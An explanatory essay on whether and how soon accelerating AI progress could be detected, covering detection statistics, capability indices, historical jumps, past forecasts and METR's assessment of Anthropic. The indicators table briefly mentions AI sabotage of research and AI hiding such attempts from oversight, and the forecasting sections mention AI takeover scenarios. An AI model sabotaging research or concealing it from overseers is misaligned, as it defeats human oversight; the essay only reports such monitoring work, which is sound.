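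A hyperbola can also fit a long record well and then fail to predict what comes next. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships rose along something close to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. About a decade earlier, Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which seems to have weighed about five times as much as any previous ship. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. In 1855, two centuries of data would have supported a forecast that ships would keep following the curve.

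### What an ideal observer would need

Li and colleagues calculate how soon an observer could detect acceleration under conditions much better than real ones. In their model of randomly timed improvements, each improvement, or idea, multiplies capability by the same factor, and some waits are much longer than others even when the average rate is steady. The observer has to choose between two hypotheses:

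- Steady progress: ideas keep arriving at the same average rate, and capability grows exponentially.
- Acceleration: each idea raises the arrival rate by a fixed percentage, which leads to a singularity.

The observer sees exactly when each idea arrives. They know the starting rate, how much each idea would raise it if progress were accelerating, and that any acceleration began with the first idea. After a set number of ideas, they decide once whether progress is accelerating, and the chance of error must be at most 5% whichever hypothesis is true.

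The number of ideas they need depends on how much each one speeds up the next. If h is the size of an idea (1 for a doubling, 0.01 for a 1% gain) and p is the growth exponent, each idea adds ℓ = (p − 1) ln(1 + h) to the logarithm of the arrival rate. When ℓ is small, the number needed is approximately

n ≈ 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

The early waits provide almost no evidence because their average length is nearly the same under both hypotheses. The difference increases with later waits, so the total evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of ideas, and doubling the number of ideas gives about eight times as much evidence.

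If p is 1.39 and each idea doubles capability, ℓ is 0.27 and each idea raises the arrival rate by 31%. The formula gives between seven and eight ideas before the observer reaches a verdict, and the exact calculation gives nine. Nine doublings raise capability 512-fold and, as in the earlier calculation, take about 17 of the expected 19 months to the singularity. By then, research is running about eleven times as fast as at the start.

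If each idea improves capability by only 1%, the observer needs 130 ideas to detect the acceleration. But small ideas arrive about every two days at first, so 130 take only 6.6 months. By then capability has risen less than fourfold, and about ten months remain. Detection comes earlier because random variation averages out over many short waits, whereas one unusually long or short wait can distort a record of nine.

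| Gain from each idea | Ideas needed | Expected months to a verdict | Expected months left | Share of expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 33% |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 9% |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 1% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research. Engineers inside a company may see hundreds of small gains, while the public sees a few new models a year. Li and colleagues note that a coarser version of a record can never be more informative than the original, so outsiders are at a disadvantage, though perhaps a smaller one than the doubling row suggests. A model that combines seventy 1% gains also doubles capability, but such models would arrive much more regularly than lucky discoveries that each double it.

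Real observers would do worse than the ideal one because they don't know the starting rate or how strong the acceleration would be. Li and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that not knowing the starting rate raises the number of ideas needed by about 60% when ideas are small. Not knowing the strength is a more serious problem. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas is enough to detect it, because a sufficiently weak acceleration is indistinguishable from steady progress in any finite record. Observers therefore have to decide beforehand on the smallest acceleration they care about.

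The numbers in the table also assume the test is run only once. An observer who ran it after every idea would have many chances to raise a false alarm and would need a stricter standard. The model doesn't cover acceleration that begins partway through the record, as might happen when AI takes over a new part of the research.

The model assumes no setbacks, no shortages of computing power or data, and a constant growth exponent. It also assumes that ideas are easy to recognise. When OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers in October, three were removed from the collection a day later because of a sign error, and anyone counting discoveries would have had to revise the count. The model's general result, that lumpy progress delays detection, matters more than its exact dates.

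### Why the date stays uncertain

Even an observer who was certain that progress is accelerating and knew every number in the model would be uncertain about the date of the singularity, because the waits for future ideas are random. When each idea doubles capability, the remaining time averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and is between 2.1 and 7.1 times that figure in nine cases out of ten.

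These multiples never change, because after each idea the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole process. When a doubling takes three months, the singularity is probably 6 to 21 months away, and when a doubling takes one week, it is probably two to seven weeks away. The range gets shorter in calendar time, but its upper end is always about 3.3 times its lower end. With 1% ideas the range is much narrower, but its relative width also stays the same.

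This is a problem for anyone who needs time to prepare. If a safety measure takes twelve months to put in place, then in the doubling case work on it must begin while a doubling still takes at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready. The worked example starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so even starting on the first day would be too late to have that chance. The result covers only the randomness that remains when everything else is known. Observers in the real world would also be uncertain about the growth exponent and other unknowns, and could become more certain as they learned them.

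### How the measure changes the curve

Researchers can't count ideas directly, so they usually chart test results. A capability index combines scores on many AI tests into one number so that models from different years can be compared. Epoch AI's index, for instance, uses 37 tests. The builders of an index must choose the tests, their weights and a scale. As with Elo ratings, changing the scale can change the shape of the curve even if every model keeps the same rank.

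The worked hyperbola can be straightened completely this way. If capability A starts at 1, define a new index

I = 1 − A^(−0.39)

Whenever A rises, I rises too, so both measures rank the models in the same order. But I rises by a constant 0.06 a month and reaches 1 at the moment A reaches infinity. A chart of A therefore shows explosive growth, while a chart of I shows steady progress towards full marks. Applying the same formula in reverse turns steady progress into explosive growth.

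In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) propose a test for runaway growth that is meant to avoid this problem. They measure the percentage by which progress speeds up when capability rises by 1%. This number is p in the growth equation, so a value above 1 would point towards a singularity. They wrongly state that rescaling the test scores leaves the number unchanged. If capability grows exponentially from a level of 1, the number is exactly 1. Adding one point to every model's capability score makes it start at 2, although no model has improved.

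A bend in the curve is therefore only as meaningful as the units. Hours of human work, money and computing power are better units than an arbitrary score because they mean something outside the index. They still leave some ambiguity, as the arguments about one model in 2026 showed.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares two assessments of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced that spring. Outside analysts placed it on the existing trend on a chart using Epoch's scale, but on Anthropic's version of the index it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess was that the results differed because Anthropic's version contained more coding tasks and more agent tasks, in which an AI carries out a job over many steps. A reader replied that both charts used Anthropic's scores, and that one converted them to Epoch's scale to include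 other companies' models. If the reader is right, the charts differed mostly in their scaling and in which models they compared. Anthropic had been behind on the index, so its jump could have been a return to the industry's trend.

Whether a model appears to be ahead of the trend also depends on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had a time horizon slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate, but on or slightly below it at 80%.

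#### Tests with a maximum score

Scores on a test marked from 0 to 100 have to flatten near the top, even if the models taking it are improving faster than ever. The resulting S-curve is therefore little evidence of how fast AI is improving. Time horizons are similarly limited by the longest task in the test set. Todd estimated from other scores that Mythos could complete tasks of about 40 hours half the time, but the longest task in METR's set at the time took 30 hours. Harder tests leave room for higher scores, but somebody then has to decide how many points on the old test equal one point on the new one. That choice can create a bend in the curve where the tests changed.

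#### The baseline period

Acceleration is relative to an earlier period. METR's time horizon, for example, has been doubling faster since 2024. If a new model doubled it in four months, that would be nearly twice as fast as the older seven-month trend but no faster than the recent one. Todd reports that Epoch also finds a faster trend on its index from early 2024. People who ask whether AI has accelerated since then are asking about a second acceleration, so the answer may be no even if the first was real.

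#### Models that nobody outside has seen

Public charts usually date a model by its release, but companies often use it internally first. A constant delay before release would only shift the whole curve to the right, but changes in the delay alter its shape. Suppose a company finishes successive models at intervals of six, five, four and three months, while the delay grows from one model to the next by zero, one, two and three months. The public then sees a new model every six months, so the release dates don't show the acceleration.

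A company can also appear to speed up merely because it waits less time before releasing its models. Mythos supposedly made six months of progress in two months, but that figure depends on which release date is used. Todd notes that if full release took another month, the same progress would have taken three months.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. It warns that automation could widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those they release. In the extreme case, AI research accelerates enormously in secret, and outsiders notice only when the resulting systems begin to act in the world. A public capability index would be least useful in this case, though the report doesn't treat it as likely and the experts at the workshop disagreed widely about it.

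### Jumps in earlier technologies

A sudden jump would be easier to notice than a gradual acceleration, and past technologies give some idea of how common jumps are. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020), a study by the research group AI Impacts that Grace's essay summarises, measures a jump by how many years earlier it arrived than the previous trend predicted. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine brings it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the jump is 95 years.

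The researchers call a jump large if it is at least 100 years ahead of the earlier trend, and robust if that trend was clear enough to show that the new point departs from it. In 38 trends they found 63 events that caused jumps of ten years or more. Only ten caused a jump that was both large and robust. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead in the speed of a short message. Penicillin did not cause a jump of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling.

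The size of some of the most dramatic jumps in technology depends heavily on what is measured and which trend it is compared with. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were growing hyperbolically.

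The trends AI Impacts studied had a large, robust jump in about one year out of a thousand, on average. It chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this is a loose upper limit on how often they occur in similar technologies. If that limit applied to AI, a single measure would have at most about a 1% chance of such a jump in ten years. But researchers track many AI measures, and a hundred independent ones would produce about one large jump per decade at that rate. A startling result on one test is therefore weak evidence that AI as a whole has departed from its trend.

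Narrow measures also seem to jump more. Sixteen trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. A test of one AI skill is probably closer to a product feature than to a measure of how useful AI is overall. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no jumps of ten years or more, but two cases are too few to conclude much.

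Hyperbolic growth passes through every level without a jump, so the base rate of jumps is less relevant to the intelligence explosion than it first appears. A change in the growth rate is a closer comparison. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43, although no single data point was very unusual. Grace counts sharp changes in the growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump in AI capability would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

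Some jumps were predictable from trends that few people had reason to watch. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Aircraft had been improving for sixteen years, but their speed did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Anyone following both speed and range could have seen the jump coming. AI research might speed up just as suddenly if systems improve steadily at the separate parts of a researcher's job and then become able to do all of it.

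### What companies could measure

Most of the trends worth watching are inside AI companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen indicators of how far AI has taken over AI research and what happens as a result:

| Indicator | Main difficulty in using it to detect acceleration |
|---|---|
| AI scores on AI research tasks | Tests reach their maximum and mostly cover coding |
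| AI alone compared with people and with mixed teams | Expensive, and the people differ from study to study |
| Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Measures safety, not speed |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Measures safety, not speed |
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed score | Has many possible causes besides automation |
| Researchers' estimates of the time AI saves them | People misjudge their own productivity |
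| AI's part in major decisions | Subjective, and says nothing about the quality of the decisions |
| How researchers spend their time | Changes whenever company priorities do |
| Defects in work done by AI | Measures the need for oversight |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Measures the need for oversight, and AI may hide them |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Hiring may continue until the last human task disappears |
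| How computing power is divided among activities | Also depends on customer demand |
| Computing power's share of research spending | Rises with larger training runs or dearer chips |
| Actions AI may take without human approval | Practice may differ from the written rules |

Only a few of these indicators measure the speed of progress. Most record how much automation has already happened, and progress can stay slow despite heavy automation if one human task holds up everything else. Thorstad's bottleneck illustration implies that research can run at most ten times as fast when AI does 90% of the work, and at most a hundred times as fast when it does 99%. A chart of automation would show that tenfold difference as a rise of nine percentage points.

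The fall in the computing power needed for a fixed score is the most useful of the fourteen metrics for detecting acceleration, because it measures how fast AI methods improve. If that rate suddenly doubled and stayed there, something would have accelerated, but it would not be clear what, because some ideas improve efficiency more in larger training runs. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs that used thirty times more computing power. A company that only bought more chips could therefore appear to have had better ideas. Telling the two apart would require the company to publish its use of computing power as well.

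Toner and colleagues also rate it as valuable and feasible to measure research progress directly, along with the length of the tasks AI can complete and researchers' own impressions. They divide AI research into levels, from engineering through running experiments and proposing ideas to setting strategy. Data on the highest level may arrive only shortly before full automation, so they suggest timing how long AI takes to move from each level to the next. They also suggest that companies disclose how far their internal models are ahead of their released ones, which would help correct the dates on public charts.

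Better data may not settle the disagreement between people who expect slow AI progress and people who expect fast progress. Toner and colleagues found that each side could explain away evidence against its view. If AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress took it as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software that would soon improve. They also disagreed about rapid automation of coding, which the fast-progress side saw as the start of a feedback loop and the other side saw as AI finishing the tasks that are easiest to specify and check.

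The most useful record would be a dated log of every efficiency gain, including the computing power used to find it and how much of the work AI did. This would be the nearest real equivalent to the ideal observer's view, and if the gains were small and frequent, it could reveal an acceleration while most of the time remained. But companies would keep the log themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and Toner and colleagues point out that companies might select what they share to attract investors. Both groups see a role for confidential reports to governments, and Chan and colleagues would also have independent organisations check the figures.

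## Dated predictions and how they turned out

Anyone can check a dated prediction once its date has passed, even without seeing a company's research log. One of the best-known dates in this field was Friday, 13 November 2026.

### The population doomsday

The date comes from a 1960 paper in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a hyperbola to them:

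N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the population and t is the year. Because the exponent is close to 1, the formula is nearly the same as dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until late 2026. For 1960 it gives 2.8 billion people; the actual number was about 3 billion. The population doubles each time the remaining period halves, and it becomes infinite late in 2026. The typical error was about 7%. The predicted date had a margin of five and a half years either side, so naming a day was a joke. According to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025), 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

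Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that people, who can communicate and cooperate, do better the more of them there are, but did not explain well why this should produce a hyperbola. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, find a better explanation in the work of the economist Michael Kremer. He assumed that technology limits how many people the world can support, and that everyone has the same chance of inventing something. A population ten times as large then has ten times the technology and ten times as many inventors, so it adds a hundred times as many people each year. This corresponds to an exponent p of 2 in the growth equation that modellers now use for AI.

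Accounts differ on when population diverged from the formula. Korotayev and Malkov date the first divergence to the 1960s, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates it to the late 1970s. But Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms finds population ahead of the formula as late as 1994 in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*.

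Most of the disagreement disappears if the population's growth rate is considered separately from its size. The formula implied population growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 2% by 1977 and 3% by 1994. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then declined. But the population was already above the curve in 1960 and stayed above it until about 1993, the date given in IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). The growth rate therefore fell below the formula's about fifteen years before the total did. For mid-2023, the formula gave 54 billion people, while the World Bank's figure was 8.06 billion.

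The main cause was that people had fewer children. Kremer's model assumes that population rises to whatever level technology can support, but in the twentieth century couples increasingly had smaller families than they could afford, so extra wealth no longer produced extra inventors at the old rate. According to the 1960 paper, holding population steady would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, and it proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to do this. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, IBTimes UK reports, and most of that fall happened without any such mechanism.

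#### What the passing of the date refutes

Nobody thought the population would become infinite. Korotayev and Malkov read the paper as a warning that the old pattern of growth had to end soon, and it did end almost at once. The passing of the predicted date is instead evidence against assuming that a curve fitting two thousand years of data will hold for another sixty.

Korotayev and Malkov's own fits show that a good match guarantees little. They fitted two kinds of hyperbola to estimates of world population and world economic output for the years 1 to 1973. The simple hyperbola divides a constant by the number of years left, and the squared one divides a constant by the square of that number.

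| Data | Curve | Variation explained | Year of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Simple | 99.91% | 2014 |
| Population | Squared | 99.63% | 2065 |
| Output | Simple | 99.56% | 1987 |
| Output | Squared | 99.86% | 2005 |

All four curves explain more than 99% of the variation, yet their dates are up to 78 years apart. A high score is weak evidence for a curve here, because nearly all the variation comes from the last two centuries and any curve that rises steeply at the end will match it. The best fit for output has the world economy becoming infinite on 23 July 2005, an "economic doomsday" that did not happen.

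The curve may not describe two thousand years of population growth so well either. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Elizabeth I to within 110. Using newer estimates, Yakovenko finds two separate curves, with growth suddenly becoming about four times as fast around 1693. The earlier curve reaches infinity in 3130, so Elizabeth would have been wrong by more than a thousand years. Yakovenko predicts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 instead of a singularity. This is also an extrapolation, and the population may already have passed that peak. If it has kept growing by about 70 million a year since 2023, it did so around the end of 2025.

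The episode is weaker evidence against feedback loops themselves. Kremer's loop seems to have run for centuries. It broke when greater wealth stopped leading to faster population growth. An AI version would replace population growth with software that companies can copy, which is why Li and colleagues describe hyperbolic growth as having returned as a hypothesis about software. This loop could also break, because copies need chips and electricity, and someone has to keep paying for them. A modeller in 1960 could not have learned from the population record that couples would soon want fewer children, and AI's record so far may likewise not show which step will fail.

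### Adams, Vinge and Kurzweil

Henry Adams first applied his law of acceleration to coal and later extended it to human thought. According to Fisher and Severini, he predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Taken literally, the prediction was wrong. Altman did write in 2025 that the takeoff had started, but Adams gave no measurement that could show whether his prediction was nearly right or the date was a coincidence. Steady doubling, as with coal, never reaches infinity by any finite date, so the prediction also required some further assumption.

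Vinge's forecast is easier to check. He wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He did not derive these dates from a formula, and Fisher and Severini note that ten years earlier he had been more confident that a singularity would come than about what would cause it. The first half of the forecast was correct, since no such intelligence arrived before 2005, but few people at the time would have disagreed with that half. The other half has four years left. The forecast dates only the arrival of a machine more intelligent than people, not the end of the human era, which he expected to follow shortly afterward.

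Kurzweil predicts AI that matches human intelligence in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. In 2005, the 2029 date looked wildly optimistic to many researchers. It no longer does, though how close AI is to matching human intelligence depends on which human abilities count.

Kurzweil bases both dates on his law of accelerating returns, in which each technology's progress levels off and a faster-improving technology replaces it. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, integrated circuits replaced transistors, and the price of computing kept falling through each change. He extends this trend to estimate when computers would match one human brain, and then when they would far exceed all human brains combined.

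He supports extending the law back over the history of the universe with a chart of milestones, including the first life, brains and tools. One axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the other shows how long the next one took to arrive. On logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, so the milestones seem to be coming faster and faster.

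The way people choose milestones can produce the same line. Suppose someone picks milestones from 10 billion years ago, 1 billion, 100 million and so on down to ten years ago. The gap between each milestone and the next is always nine-tenths of the earlier one's age, so the points form a perfectly straight line whatever the events were. People tend to choose in roughly this way because they know far more about the last thousand years than about any thousand years of the Jurassic. A scholar making such a list in 1600 would have included the printing press and Columbus, and the line would have pointed to 1600.

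Kurzweil replies that he used fifteen lists from different sources, which agree fairly well. But the people who compiled them in modern times all look back from about the same moment, so they would tend to share the bias. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose milestones Kurzweil draws on, fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to thirteen such lists in 2002. He preferred the S-curve, which implied that the pace of change had already peaked and would decline. That forecast looks poor for AI. Still, if the same milestones can support both an approaching singularity and a long slowdown, they are not much help in choosing between them.

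Population and economic output are better evidence for acceleration because nobody has to select the data points. Both grew at rising rates for centuries, but the population record shows that this kind of acceleration can stop.

### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts of AI capability have had a better few years than forecasts of infinity. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 people to answer 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in general. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 questions had known answers. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely:

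| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Neither group could claim to have seen the gold-medal score of July 2025 coming, but it was a much worse miss for the superforecasters.

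The forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. Applying a general rule such as "experts underestimate progress" would therefore have made the climate forecasts worse. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat the very simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events or slowly changing quantities, which suit such methods.

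### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a year-by-year story about how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams thinks it has held up surprisingly well. The story predates ChatGPT, but it described chatbots and AI assistants becoming a large business. Some of its other predictions were wrong, and at least one was too cautious. Kokotajlo expected AI to match expert players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to have divided the internet into separate political territories by 2026, which has not happened in the form he described.

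His better-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which he and several co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI learns to program without human help in 2027, speeds up its own development and becomes superintelligent later that year. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity.

At the end of December 2025 the group, now called the AI Futures Project, published a new model with later dates. A Japanese report, 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the model's central dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. It attributes the delay to physical constraints in the new model, such as shortages of power and chips. Kokotajlo says in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that the group's expected dates were later than 2027 even when it came out. Publishing a 2027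 scenario while expecting later dates can be consistent, because the single most likely year for an event may come well before the year by which it has an even chance of having happened.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their predicted dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also conceded "huge weaknesses" in using METR's time horizon to predict when coding would be automated. Nobody knew what length of task corresponded to a fully automated programmer, or whether any finite length did. The forecasters now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers' work.

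On 10 November, the group returned its forecast to 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive that year if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

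The reason was METR's assessment that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration behind Anthropic's roughly doubled pace. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put the real world five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

How accurate *AI 2027* has been so far depends on the measure, and it does very badly on the one used in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). *AI 2027* originally forecast that AI would by now complete software tasks that take several months. According to Naam, company data show AI succeeding 80% of the time on real research tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. The forecast was therefore too high by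 a factor of more than a hundred. Some of that gap was expected, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones, and *AI 2027* had warned about the difference. But even the benchmark-based estimates that Naam cites are only 30 to 40 hours, or about one working week, which is still far short of several months.

If both assessments are right, AI began to speed up research earlier than the scenario predicted, even though it is far behind schedule on the months-long tasks that the scenario had associated with such a speedup. The "five months ahead" figure is the less certain of the two, since METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3. At the low end, if AI's share of the speedup were still 80%, AI would be making progress only about 1.24 times as fast.

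### Who changed their minds in late 2026

Others besides Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their predictions earlier, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of the reactions to METR's report. Lifland had moved the date by which he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also shifted towards earlier dates. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months at the current pace, and called for a pause.

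METR's staff had not expected much acceleration either, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had predicted that AI would speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

Mowshowitz thinks the direction of these revisions is right but worries that some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He changed his forecast only slightly, because he thought the companies' earlier statements already pointed this way. Naam wants forecasters to revise their forecasts in the opposite direction, now that they can see how AI performs in ordinary research.

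Several respected people changed their minds in the same fortnight, but most of them were reacting to one report about one company, so their changes of mind are not separate pieces of evidence. Anthropic redacted parts of that report. If METR's estimate turns out to be too high, many of these forecasts will have to move back together.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast about four years later and then about four years earlier, all within nineteen months, which suggests that its dates are imprecise. Changing a forecast is not a fault in itself, and the group states its reasons, gives probabilities and discusses why its model failed. But a date that has moved so far so quickly is best read as a summary of the latest evidence, and it would be as unwise to plan only around 2027 as to ignore it.

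### From a forecasting record to a rupture

Good forecasts of AI's abilities make the same people's predictions of a rupture a little more believable, but much less than it may seem. The tournament tested something close to this and found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about the long-run risk of catastrophe. The result isn't decisive, because the short-run questions covered hydrogen prices as well as AI, and someone might be good at forecasting AI alone.

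The Olympiad result was 3.7 times as likely under the domain experts' forecast as under the superforecasters'. As a rough calculation, suppose a reader gives equal odds to fast and slow AI progress and treats the result as favouring fast progress by that ratio. The reader's confidence in fast progress then rises from 50% to 79%. If the reader thinks a rupture has a 50% chance under fast progress and 5% under slow progress, its overall chance rises from 27.5% to about 40%. If the chance under fast progress is only 10%, and the slow-progress figure stays the same, the overall chance rises from 7.5% to about 9%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how likely capable machines are to transform society, which the Olympiad result does not test.

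Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, forecasts AI's capabilities separately from its adoption. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He then allows for a "diffusion gap" before AI actually does half of them, with a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten.

There is also a selection effect, since many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and readers now remember Kokotajlo's scenario partly because it did well. If a hundred people had each published a guess with a one-in-twenty chance of looking good, about five would have looked good by chance. His record is more impressive than that, because the scenario was detailed and he has kept making forecasts in public. Even so, his group's model gave less than a 4% chance to the speedup the group now believes in. The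 speed of the feedback loop remains hard to predict, even for the people who study it most closely and have predicted AI's next steps well.

Sceptics make the opposite inference from a long list of false alarms. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous compilation, includes several by pioneers of the field:

- Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.
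- Simon said in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.
- Good, in the same year, thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000.
- Hans Moravec, a roboticist, said in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010.

These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates from eminent people, but they are weak evidence that the event will never come. Until something happens for the first time, every predicted date that has passed is wrong, so a series of missed dates looks the same whether the event is ten years away or impossible. The chess prediction came true 29 years late, when Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. The archive classes its entries as falsified or still open. It has no category for predictions that came true or for sceptics who underestimated AI, so nobody can calculate a success rate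 from it.

A failed prediction should count most against a new one that relies on the same reasoning. Moravec extrapolated the growth of computer hardware, as Kurzweil does, so his error is a fair objection to Kurzweil's dates. Simon was writing about programs built from hand-written rules, so his error has little bearing on METR's measurements at Anthropic. Von Foerster's hyperbola is more relevant to current models of AI progress, because it also described a loop in which growth produced more inventors. Its failure is a good reason to ask AI modellers which step in their loop might fail, but not to assume that some step must fail before anything dramatic happens.

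Among the predictions still open, Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029, and Vinge's range runs to the end of 2030. The tournament's next questions also resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

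## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of any speedup was due to AI. Their report changed many forecasts in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. The METR staff held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Mowshowitz lists other information they saw, including test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and headcount, and the company's spending on AI agents.

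METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the staff on the project hold this view, though they disagreed about the evidence and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They had reasons to expect a smaller acceleration, because research gets harder as it goes on and progress has depended heavily on computing power. A sharp acceleration would therefore probably need some other input to grow very fast, and the obvious candidate is the labour of AI systems.

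### How firm the factor of two is

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval doesn't account for every choice in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons why 1.4 is lower than 1.9. Anthropic's early scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests, which would make the industry's earlier progress look faster than it was and mean that 1.9 is closer to the truth.

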